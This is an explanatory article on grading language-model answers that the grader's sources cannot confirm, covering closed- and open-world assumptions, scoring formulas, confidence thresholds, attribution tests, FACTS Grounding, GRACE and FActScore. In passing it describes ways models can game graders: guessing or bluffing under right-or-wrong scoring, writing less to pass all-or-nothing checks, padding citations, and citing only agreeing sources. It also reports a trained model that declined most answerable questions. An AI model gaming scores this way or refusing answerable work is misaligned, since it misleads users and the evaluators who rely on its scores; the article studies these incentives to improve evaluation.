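# Grading AI claims that the evaluator's sources cannot confirm

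## What a grader can check, and three ways to treat the rest

Developers grade the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to compare models and to train them. The grader can be a person, a program or another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge in this role. Any grader needs reference material to check answers against, such as a supplied document, an answer key, an encyclopedia, search results or the grader's own memory. This material nearly always has gaps, and the grader still has to score the many statements it doesn't cover.

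Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie, and the model answers that she was born in Warsaw in 1871 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The grader has only a short record to check this against. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey on gaps in large fact databases, uses this record as its running example. The record gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and her birth year as 1867. It lists two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal.

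The grader first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. This answer has three. The birthplace is *supported* because the record backs it. The birth year is *contradicted* because the record gives a different year, and a person has only one. The chemistry prize is *unsettled* because the record neither backs it nor rules it out, since a person can win more than one prize. Curie did win it, but a grader with only this record can't find that out. If the model had falsely written that Curie was an Australian citizen, that claim would also be unsettled, and the record would give the grader no reason to trust it less than the true claim about the prize.

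A claim can also have support and still be false, because the record that supports it can be wrong. Researchers use "attribution" to mean whether a source backs a statement, and they treat this separately from whether the statement is true.

The three-way split is standard in automated fact-checking. *FEVER* (2018), a dataset of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia, uses the labels Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. The annotators judged whether the sentences they had selected, taken alone, gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to believe it false. They chose NotEnoughInfo when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the question. A grader with only the labels supported and unsupported would mark both Curie's wrong birth year and her real chemistry prize as unsupported.

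There are three basic policies for an unsettled claim:

- **Penalize.** The grader scores the claim as if it were false, so the chemistry prize costs the model as much as the wrong birth year.
- **Abstain.** The grader gives no verdict and leaves the claim out of the score. (A model can decline as well, by answering "I don't know". The name for that is model abstention.)
- **Defer.** The grader lets another judgment stand in for its own. It can defer to the model, which means giving the claim the credit of a true one, or it can refer the claim onward to a deeper search, a stronger grader or a human expert.

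Deferring to the model takes no time or money, but it leaves the claim unchecked. Referring the claim onward takes both but can find the answer. For example, a list of Nobel laureates includes Curie under chemistry. Sometimes the search finds nothing, and the grader must still penalize the claim, abstain or take the model's word.

### Missing from the record: false or unknown?

Database researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) described two ways a question-answering system can treat a statement it can't derive from its database. It can treat the statement as false, which is the *closed-world assumption*, or as unknown, which is the *open-world assumption*.

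Reiter's example of a closed world is an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a traveller rightly concludes that the flight doesn't connect them. The closed-world assumption also reduces the number of entries a database needs. Reiter's toy school has four teachers and three students, which makes twelve possible pairs, and the table lists only the four in which the teacher teaches the student. Without the assumption, someone would have to enter the other eight as explicit negatives. Until then, the question "Who does not teach student B?" would return no names, even though two of the teachers have no entry for B.

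Reiter stressed that the closed-world assumption requires total knowledge of the domain. He thought most applications justified the assumption, which was probably fair for the databases of 1977. Razniewski and colleagues still find it reasonable for a company's list of employees or for student enrolment, where nobody becomes a student without signing up. It is unrealistic for databases that people assemble from the web. But under the open-world assumption, a database that stores only positive facts can never answer "No". If asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, it would answer "Unknown", whereas a closed-world system would answer "No".

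A grader that penalizes unsettled claims in effect treats the reference material as a closed world, while one that abstains treats it as an open world. Deferring to the model goes further than either assumption, since neither counts a missing fact as true.

Reiter also showed that the closed-world assumption can produce contradictions. A database that contains only the statement "A or B" proves neither A nor B, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. A consistent database without such either-or statements (a Horn database) avoids this problem, but ordinary prose can contain them. For example, an article may report that one of two brothers wrote a letter without identifying which. A grader that penalizes everything it can't confirm will mark both "the older brother wrote it" and "the younger brother wrote it" as false, although the article implies that one of them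 did.

Most reference material is complete on some points and patchy on others, so database researchers also work with *partial-closed* worlds, in which the closed-world assumption applies only to certain parts. In one simple version, the partial completeness assumption, they assume that a record with at least one value for a property has all of them, and they assume nothing if it has none. So if a record lists no pets for Curie, she may or may not have had any.

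Fact-checkers reason in much the same way. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor to FEVER that adds tables as evidence, discusses the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer and mentions no second nationality or tie to Canada. FEVER requires explicit evidence to refute a claim, so this one would be labelled NotEnoughInfo under its rules. Aly and colleagues considered that verdict unnatural, because a reader of the article has no reason to think Shakira could be Canadian. They told annotators to label a claim Refuted if it would mislead them, given the evidence they had found.

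This seems right for Shakira, whose article is long and would surely mention a Canadian passport. The same reasoning fails on the sample record for Curie, which lists only Polish citizenship. She also held Russian and French citizenship, so the true claim "Curie was a French citizen" would be marked refuted. Aly and colleagues concede that their rule leaves more room for ambiguity, because the verdict partly depends on what an annotator expects to find on a Wikipedia page. They do report very high agreement between annotators who had picked identical evidence. Only about 5% of the claims in FEVEROUS were labeled as having insufficient information, against 26% in FEVER. The new rule may explain some of that drop, but the claims and the evidence also differed.

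How safely a grader can treat a value missing from a database as false depends heavily on the property. Razniewski and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers tried to predict whether a database had every value of a given property for a given person. They combined several weak signals, such as how popular the person was and whether the entry had stopped changing. Completeness was trivial to predict for birthplace, nationality and gender, although Curie's citizenships are an exception. The combined method scored between 90% and 100% on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses, for nine of the ten properties tested. The exception was spouses, because it remained hard to tell whether somebody had been married more often than the database showed.

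### How much silence is worth

A short formula makes this more precise. Let *t* be the share of a model's claims that are true. Let *c* be the coverage, the chance that a true claim finds support in the reference material, and let *s* be the chance that the grader wrongly marks a false claim as supported. Then the probability that a claim is true, given that it found no support, is

P(true | not supported) = t(1 − c) / [t(1 − c) + (1 − t)(1 − s)]

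The top line counts true claims that miss out on support. The bottom line adds the false claims that also go without it.

A good model on a topic with middling coverage might have t = 0.9, c = 0.7 and s = 0.05. Out of 1,000 claims, 900 are true, and the grader finds no support for 270 of those. It also finds none for 95 of the 100 false claims. If it counts all 365 unsupported claims as errors, it is wrong about 270 of them, or 74%.

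Now take a weak model on a well-documented topic, with t = 0.5, c = 0.95 and the same s. Only 25 of the 500 true claims miss out on support, alongside 475 of the 500 false ones. An unsupported claim is now true just 5% of the time, and penalizing it is nearly always correct. Swapping the coverage figures between the two models shows that both the model and the topic matter:

| Share of claims that are true (t) | Coverage 0.7 | Coverage 0.95 |
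|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% of unsupported claims are true | 32% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 5% |

Silence counts against a claim whenever c is larger than s. Even in the favourable case, it lowers the probability that the claim is true from 90% to 74%. The rule "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore too strong for graders, but silence can be very weak evidence, and it is decisive only when coverage is high. With c = 0.7 and s = 0.05, an unsupported claim is still more likely true than false if the model gets more than about 76% of its claims right.

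Coverage also varies within an encyclopedia. Razniewski and colleagues define the related notion of recall separately for each query, as the number of matching facts in the database divided by the number in an ideal database that contains every true fact of that kind. If Curie received 37 awards in all, as their example supposes, then the sample record with its two awards has a recall of 2/37, or about 5.4%. With that value for c, and with s still at 0.05 and t at 0.9, an unsupported claim about one of her awards is still 90% likely to be true, so the lack of support is almost no evidence against it. The record does contain her birth year, so a claim that gives a different year is almost certainly false.

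A grader can also fail to find a fact that is in its reference material. The survey's reasons why databases are incomplete apply well to graders: the sources have gaps, some documents are inaccessible, and the software that reads them misses facts. On TACRED, a popular test of extracting facts from text, the best systems at the time of the survey recovered only 75% of the facts. A grader with a poor search tool therefore has low coverage even when it can search the whole web.

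The formula counts contradicted and unsettled claims together because it only distinguishes supported claims from unsupported ones. A grader that uses only those two labels loses useful information. Suppose that in the 1,000-claim example the reference material contradicts 40 of the 95 unsupported false claims and none of the true ones. That leaves 325 unsettled claims, of which 270 are true, so the share that is true rises from 74% of unsupported claims to 83% of unsettled ones.

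### What each policy teaches a model

Grading also changes models. In training, developers turn the grader's verdicts into a reward, a number for each output, and outputs with high reward become more likely. How the grader treats unsettled claims therefore affects what the model will later assert or leave out. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

A model is writing an answer and can include one more claim about an obscure subject. The claim earns 1 point if it is supported, −1 if it is contradicted and *u* if it is unsettled. Leaving it out earns 0. The model gives the claim a probability *p* of being true, and the calculation takes that estimate to be accurate. True claims find support 30% of the time and are otherwise unsettled. The reference material contradicts false claims 30% of the time, and the rest are unsettled as well. No false claim finds support.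 The expected score for asserting the claim is then

p(0.3 + 0.7u) + (1 − p)(−0.3 + 0.7u) = 0.3(2p − 1) + 0.7u

| Policy for unsettled claims | Well-founded claim (p = 0.9) | Probable invention (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize (u = −1) | −0.46 | −0.94 |
| Abstain (u = 0) | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Defer to the model (u = 1) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Leaving a claim out earns 0, so including it helps only if its average score is positive. Penalizing claims the grader cannot confirm discourages every claim on this subject, whether well-founded or invented, because even one that is certain to be true loses 0.4 points on average. Full credit instead rewards invention, since a claim with no chance of being true still earns 0.4.

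Abstaining gets both cases right partly because the reference material contradicts some of the false claims. If the material contradicted none of them, the expected score at u = 0 would be 0.3p, which is never negative, so the model could only gain by bluffing.

A grader could try a value in between, such as u = −0.2. Asserting a claim then raises the expected score only when p is above about 0.73. That threshold seems sensible, but it depends on the reference material. On a still more obscure subject, where the sources support only 10% of true claims and contradict only 10% of false ones, the same small penalty means that asserting even a certain claim lowers the expected score. A fixed penalty for unsettled claims is therefore harsher on obscure subjects, whatever the model knows about them.

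Referring claims onward leaves fewer of them unsettled. Suppose a deeper search raises both 30% figures to 80%. Under the penalty of −1, the well-founded claim now scores 0.44 and the probable invention scores −0.84. Under full credit, they score 0.84 and −0.44. Both policies now reward the well-founded claim and penalize the probable invention, so a grader with a good search tool can use a crude rule for the claims that are still unsettled.

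### Confidence targets

Bad incentives also occur in tests where the grader has the right answer to every question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep hallucinating, or presenting plausible falsehoods as fact. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that scoring, any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. OpenAI's blog post on the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none.

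Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still expect a better score by guessing when the search fails. Scoring that rewards guessing is also very common. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

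Their remedy is to charge for errors and to put the charge in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold, here called *q*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs q/(1 − q) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than q, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated confidence. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 0.9 means 9. At q = 0 there is no penalty and the rule is back to ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Exams for people have used such penalties for a long time, among them India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

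The choice of scoring can change which model looks better. OpenAI's post compares two of its small models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with an answer key. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher. If each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

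In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison after telling both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% of the questions to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had apparently been withholding some correct answers, but it had been withholding far more wrong ones, since its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

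They also tried a simple safeguard on four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), all of which now have successors. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the questions didn't state how answers would be scored, the safeguard cut errors for every model but also cut accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have left the safeguard out. When the questions did state the scoring, the safeguard improved all four models' average scores at every penalty level, including zero.

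Stating the penalty didn't make the models calibrated, however. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. These experiments changed only the prompts, not the models' training. The claim that right-or-wrong grading causes hallucinations during development rests on a strong argument from incentives, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under both kinds of scoring.

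One reason to state the threshold openly, instead of using one penalty for all tests, is that some errors do more harm than others. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that real users seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Long answers are also difficult to grade. The 2025 paper counts a response with one or more falsehoods as simply an error, but notes that counting the errors would be more natural for something like a biography.

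Counting unconfirmed claims as errors makes the score depend again on gaps in the reference material, because the threshold works as intended only if the grader can recognize a correct answer. Suppose the grader counts every claim it can't confirm as an error and never finds support for a false one. A claim then earns its point only if it is true *and* the reference material covers it, which happens with probability p × c. Including the claim raises the expected score only when p × c is greater than the threshold q. At a coverage of 0.7, a nominal confidence threshold of 50% becomes 71% in practice. With a nominal threshold of 75%, the model scores best by leaving out even the claims it is certain of.

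## Grading answers only against supplied or cited documents

A grader can get around gaps in its reference material by asking only whether the material states a claim. It can check whether the short record on Marie Curie lists the chemistry prize, even though the record can't settle whether she won it. The closed-world assumption holds for this narrower question, because anything missing from a document is something the document doesn't state. The grader can therefore fail every claim it doesn't find without being wrong about the document, but the score no longer measures whether the claims are true.

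Some developers supply the document with the question, while others let the model find and cite its own sources. Either way, they tell the grader to use only those texts to judge whether the answer is supported.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave this kind of grading a formal definition, which they called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A sentence meets it under four conditions:

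- The system supplies, along with the sentence, identified parts of some body of text, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
- With the context filled in, the sentence is a statement that can stand alone, and not a question or a command.
- A typical reader would accept that statement with the words "according to this source" in front of it, at whatever level of confidence the grader requires.

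In the paper's main example, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". The grader expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source paragraph gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the answer passes.

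How much inference to allow depends on the reader. A source that lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy.

One unsupported detail can make a whole answer fail. One question in the study asked which musical contains the song "You'll Never Walk Alone". The model's answer called it a show tune from the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical *Carousel*. The source was a passage about Liverpool Football Club, whose fans sing the song, and it named the musical and its writers but not the year. *Carousel* did open in 1945, but annotators failed the answer because the passage didn't include the date, and they would have had to fail a wrong date for the same reason.

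Rashkin and colleagues deliberately distinguish attribution from truth. They treat the source as given and leave its trustworthiness to separate checks. They consider checking text against a known source necessary but not sufficient for ensuring the text's quality.

In a test of whether people could apply the definition, five of nine trained annotators judged each output. On summaries of news articles, a system that copied whole sentences from the article passed 99.4% of the time, and one that wrote its own sentences passed 87.2%. The human-written summaries in the dataset passed only 54.1%. These came from highlights that journalists had written to accompany each article, sometimes relying on a picture, a headline or what their readers already knew. One summary failed because it mentioned that Blackpool were bottom of their football division, a detail that sports readers would probably find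 useful but that the article left out.

The test also doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful. When a user asked what era the British Invasion in music happened in, a model listed its leading bands. The answer passed because the source contained that list.

### Raters who judged by the quotation

At about the same time, two laboratories began training models on human judgments of this kind. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. The model copied extracts from the pages it visited and wrote its answer from them. Human labelers saw two answers to the same question, each with its extracts, and chose the better one. The developers trained a second model on about 16,000 of these choices to predict which answers labelers would prefer, and used it to pick the best of up to 64 attempts at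 each question.

The extracts spared each labeler from having to research the question independently. Nakano and colleagues considered such research difficult and subjective, and they note that checking an answer often takes expertise even with a search engine. In 56% of comparisons, labelers preferred the best model's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of that model's answers were true.

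*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that had to back its answer with a word-for-word quotation. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. They could use their own knowledge against an answer but not in its favor, because they had to mark it as unsupported if they happened to know it was false or needed any further information to be convinced.

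On a selection of factual questions, 80% of GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported, as were 67% of its answers to requests for longer explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the model declined to answer the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest.

Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and that a supported claim can still be false. The system relied on whatever pages Google Search returned. It also wrote the answer before the quotation, so the quotation only had to fit that answer. The model had the retrieved pages as input when it wrote the answer, and they may well have shaped it, but the training did not ensure that the quotation reflected the model's actual reason for the answer.

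The more pages a model can search, the more likely it is to find one that seems to support a false claim. Suppose each page has a 10% chance of containing a sentence that seems to support a given false claim, independently of the other pages. A model that reads ten pages will then find at least one such sentence 65% of the time. If half of the model's claims are true and it finds support for 95% of the true ones, a supported claim is true only 59% of the time. If it found support for only 5% of the false claims, that figure would be 95%.

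### FACTS Grounding

When a benchmark supplies the document, the model can't choose a convenient source. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a public ranking of models using 1,719 prompts, each containing a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The organizers keep half of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. The documents average 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), with a maximum of 32,000, and come from fields such as finance, law and medicine. In one prompt, the document is a study of pregnancy after 40, and the user wants a summary of three kinds of complications. The organizers left out requests that need creative writing, expert knowledge or mathematics.

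Several language models each judge whether the document or the request supports every informative claim in a response. A response fails if even one of these claims is unsupported. A model's score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over the judges. The original version used judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because models tend to favor their own output. In this test, they rated their own responses about 3% higher on average.

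Judges treat a true statement from the model's memory the same as an invented one. If a document on economic systems names Adam Smith and the model adds that he published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the response fails unless the document gives that date. Two of the three original judges worked from a prompt that told them to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. In the prompt's example, which uses a text about the colors of apples and bananas, "Bananas are green" is contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. Either label fails the response in the final score. Judges were also told not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", so whether a commonplace fact passes depends on what a judge finds trivial.

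Failing a whole response for one ungrounded claim penalizes long answers more than short ones, so a model can raise its score by writing less. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being grounded, an answer with ten claims passes 82% of the time and one with forty passes 45% of the time.

Jacovi and colleagues anticipated this and added an eligibility check. The judges also decide whether a response properly addresses the request, and an evasive one counts as inaccurate even if it is well grounded. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the financial report but useless. In the original version, a response was ineligible only if all three judges rejected it. The check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved the leading model,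 Gemini 1.5 Flash, into second place.

The eligibility check probably catches only the worst cases. Each judge agreed with human labels between 67% and 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that two thirds of the test responses had the same label, so a judge that always gave that label would have done about as well. An answer can also be short and cautious without being evasive enough to fail the check.

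Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a second version with the same prompts but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It has replaced the original, according to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page. To choose the judges, the organizers compared candidates with human ratings of 320 responses, of which 252 were grounded. The published precision and recall figures reveal how often the two winners were wrong:

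| Judge | Grounded responses it failed | Ungrounded responses it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 (17%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 (27%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |

A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the human raters more often than either of these, but it would have caught no errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of response. If the same error rates held on the leaderboard, a model that never strayed from the document would score about 78%, and one that strayed in every response would score about 42%. The error rates can't be exactly the same there, because a few models score below 42%, though the eligibility check may partly explain those scores.

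In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led this version with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The newsletter writer Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 was first by March 2026, with 76.17%. All of these models now have successors. The top score on the original version was 83.6%, but the two versions can't be compared because the judges changed. With the best score this close to 78%, much of the remaining shortfall may be judge error rather than model error.

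Staying within a document is a separate skill from knowing facts. On the same leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the test of recall (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on grounding. The other models' scores show no consistent pattern of better recall going with worse grounding, although a model that knows more has more outside facts it could add to an answer.

The leaderboard applies the strict rule in only some of its tests. In its test of questions about images, the judge looks for claims that contradict a list of facts, common knowledge or the image itself. The judge doesn't penalize a claim that these sources neither confirm nor contradict, though the same claim would make a response fail the grounding test.

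### How much of Wikipedia would pass

Accepted human writing often fails the attribution test as well. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, checked 1,485 articles about people. They used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to split the text into atomic claims and rate how well the evidence supported each one. Under Wikipedia's rules, the body of an article should cite sources and the introduction should summarize the body, so the introduction often has no citations. The study therefore compared nearly 50,000 introductory claims with the body and 100,000 body claims with their cited sources.

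The article body did not support 19.3% of the introductory claims, and the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the body claims. Of the introductory claims, 82% could not be traced to an outside source because the body sentences that supported them had no citations.

Few of these claims are likely to be false. Many introductions give dates and places of birth or death that appear nowhere else in the article. Many articles also rely on books or paywalled pages, but the study covered only sources that anyone can open online. Editors often put one citation at the start or end of a paragraph to cover all of it, which makes it hard to match claims with sources. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. In a pilot with 160 claims, agreement between human annotators was moderate (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other.

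Some supported claims are also hard to confirm because their evidence is scattered through the source. When a body claim needed two or three sentences of evidence, those sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart. Standard search methods did well when a single sentence was enough, but their scores dropped by double digits when the evidence spanned several. A grader that reads only the best-matching passage would reject claims that the full source supports.

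Under FACTS Grounding's all-or-nothing rule, almost no passage of Wikipedia would pass. If 26.5% of claims lack support and are spread at random, a ten-claim passage would be fully supported less than 5% of the time. Unsupported claims probably cluster, so the true figure is likely higher, but a model that wrote as well as Wikipedia's editors would still score very poorly. Other graders, including FActScore, which measures accuracy in long answers, use Wikipedia itself as the reference.

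### Training a model to quote or decline

Developers can also build the attribution test into a reward. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions from passages retrieved by a search tool. The models had to quote their evidence if the passages were sufficient and otherwise say that they were insufficient.

In half of the training examples, the researchers made sure the passages containing the answer were present. In the other half, they replaced those passages with distractors. The distractors came from several search tools, so some were close to the question's topic and others weren't. The model could choose to begin its response either with a section of quoted evidence or with a section warning that the evidence was insufficient and that it was relying on its own knowledge. In both formats, it then gave an answer.

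The reward builds up in steps:

1. A response in neither format earns 0, and grading stops.
2. A response in a valid format earns 0.5. If it chose the wrong format for the passages, grading stops there.
3. A correct choice earns another 1 point. A response that rightly warned of insufficient evidence therefore finishes with 1.5.
4. A response that rightly quoted evidence can earn more, depending on how closely its quotation and its answer match the ones in the dataset.

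The answer that follows a warning does not affect the reward, whether it is right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues left it unscored so that relying on memory would not increase the reward. The model may still answer from memory if it labels the answer.

The extra points for quoting favor that format over warning. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the chance that the passages are sufficient, and let *C* be its estimate of the extra points for a good quotation and answer. Quoting then earns 0.5 + p(1 + C) on average, and warning earns 0.5 + (1 − p), so quoting scores higher whenever p is above 1/(2 + C). With C = 1, the threshold is one in three, so the reward can favor answering even when the evidence is probably insufficient.

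The tests used QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. A language model judged the responses. On questions without sufficient evidence, a response counted as correct only if it disclosed that the evidence was insufficient, so a guess without that disclosure was marked wrong even when it matched the right answer.

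| Model and test | Answerable questions: correct before → after training | Unanswerable questions: disclosed before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

On QASPER, both models acknowledged missing evidence far more often and lost little accuracy. On HotpotQA, the gain for Qwen3-4B was small, and Llama 3.1 8B went from declining too often to answering too often. The reward favors answering, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the shift. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Their method also needs datasets in which people have already marked the key evidence.

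Two earlier training methods each rewarded only half of the task and left the model poor at the other half. ARENA rewards evidence-based answers but doesn't account for missing evidence. After ARENA training, Qwen3-4B disclosed that evidence was missing on just 20.7% of the unanswerable QASPER questions, half its rate without any training. After TrustAlign training, the same model instead declined 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but correctly answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones.

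### When the document is the right standard

Strict grounding suits a task in which the user wants to know what a document contains. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease, and the model writes that the landlord must give 24 hours' notice before entering. If the lease has no such clause, a grader should fail the summary, even though local law may well require the notice, because the tenant will think the clause is in the lease and may quote it to the landlord.

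The case for grading only against the supplied documents is even stronger when a model summarizes a patient record. Most patients have no drug allergies, so a model that adds "no known allergies" will usually be right. But a doctor who reads the line will assume that somebody asked the patient. If nobody did, the summary is dangerous even though the line is probably true.

The same rule can suppress a warning the doctor needs. If the record lists both warfarin, a blood thinner, and ibuprofen, a good summary would point out that together they raise the risk of serious bleeding. That warning is true and urgent, but a strict grader fails the summary for including it because it isn't in the record. This is reasonable in FACTS Grounding, where the prompt tells the model to use only the supplied document. It becomes a problem if developers treat the score as a measure of general factual accuracy,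 or train a model on it for tasks where users want background knowledge.

In a format like GRACE's, the model puts what the record contains in one part of the answer and its own remarks in a separate, labeled part. The grader can then be strict about the first part without discouraging the second. But if the second part isn't scored, the reward does nothing to discourage false remarks there.

Grading against a source can also fail when the source contains errors. If a patient's record gives the wrong blood type, a summary that repeats it passes and one that gives the right type fails. "The record gives the blood type as A" is true even if the patient's blood is type B, whereas "the patient has type A blood" is false. An AIS grader passes both, because it reads each claim as if it began with "according to this source". Developers who want models to distinguish the two could require them to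 write those words wherever the source might be wrong.

Some habits that have little to do with accuracy also raise attribution scores. Copying from the source is the safest, as the news summaries showed. In another AIS test, on chat about Wikipedia topics, a model trained to stay close to its source passed 92.4% of the time, while the human chat partners passed 15.6% of the time. The people scored lower mainly because they mixed in their own experiences and opinions. The model did not always answer the question. When a user asked what a good age to have children would be, it replied that a good parent may be referred to as a "good parent".

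A system can also raise its score easily by citing more passages. Under the AIS definition, an extra passage can add support but rarely reduces it, so a system that cannot identify which passage supports its claim scores best by citing several. The reader then has to search through them. GRACE discourages this by comparing the quotation with the marked evidence in both directions, so extra text lowers the score just as missing text does.

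A model can also write its answer from memory and look for a citation afterwards. The citation may still be good, because when the model found a passage doesn't affect whether it supports the claim. But a model that searches only for sources that agree with its answer will not report those that disagree, and a grader can't detect the omission without looking beyond the sources the model chose.

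## Checking long answers against Wikipedia and the web

Most questions to a chatbot come without a document, so the grader has to find its own evidence. If a user asks for a biography of Marie Curie, a model can write thirty or forty statements from memory. Since 2023 researchers have mostly graded such answers by splitting them into atomic claims, looking each one up in Wikipedia or on the web, and reporting the share that the sources support. They usually read that share as a measure of accuracy, so gaps in the sources can make an answer look less accurate than it is.

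### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern with biographies. They asked three systems of the time (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search engine PerplexityAI) to write about 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They then graded the answers in three steps:

1. *Extraction.* A language model split each sentence into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the result. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia listed three television programmes and became eight claims, including that she appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show and what the letters stand for.
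2. *Retrieval.* Other annotators looked for evidence in the English Wikipedia.
3. *Verdict.* They labeled each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. A claim is irrelevant if it has nothing to do with the prompt or builds on a claim that failed. Wikipedia did not back Garcia's appearance in one of the programmes, so the claim that this programme is a TV show became irrelevant.

An answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals. Irrelevant claims seem to count against the model, because the published percentages only work out if those claims stay in the total. ChatGPT's labels were 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant. These add up to 85.8%, and 50.0 divided by 85.8 gives its published score of 58.3%. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

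FActScore's "Not-supported" label covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention, so the score penalizes claims that Wikipedia can't settle. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, uses the same formula.

Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims by hand to see why they had received that label. For 43% of them, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. Judging another 23% wrong required reading the whole page, often because the page lacked something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. One of these claims put the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, although neither one's Wikipedia page mentions the other. Treating that as an error is reasonable, since film pages usually list their cast. It is harder to defend for the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, because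 an encyclopedia could easily leave that out.

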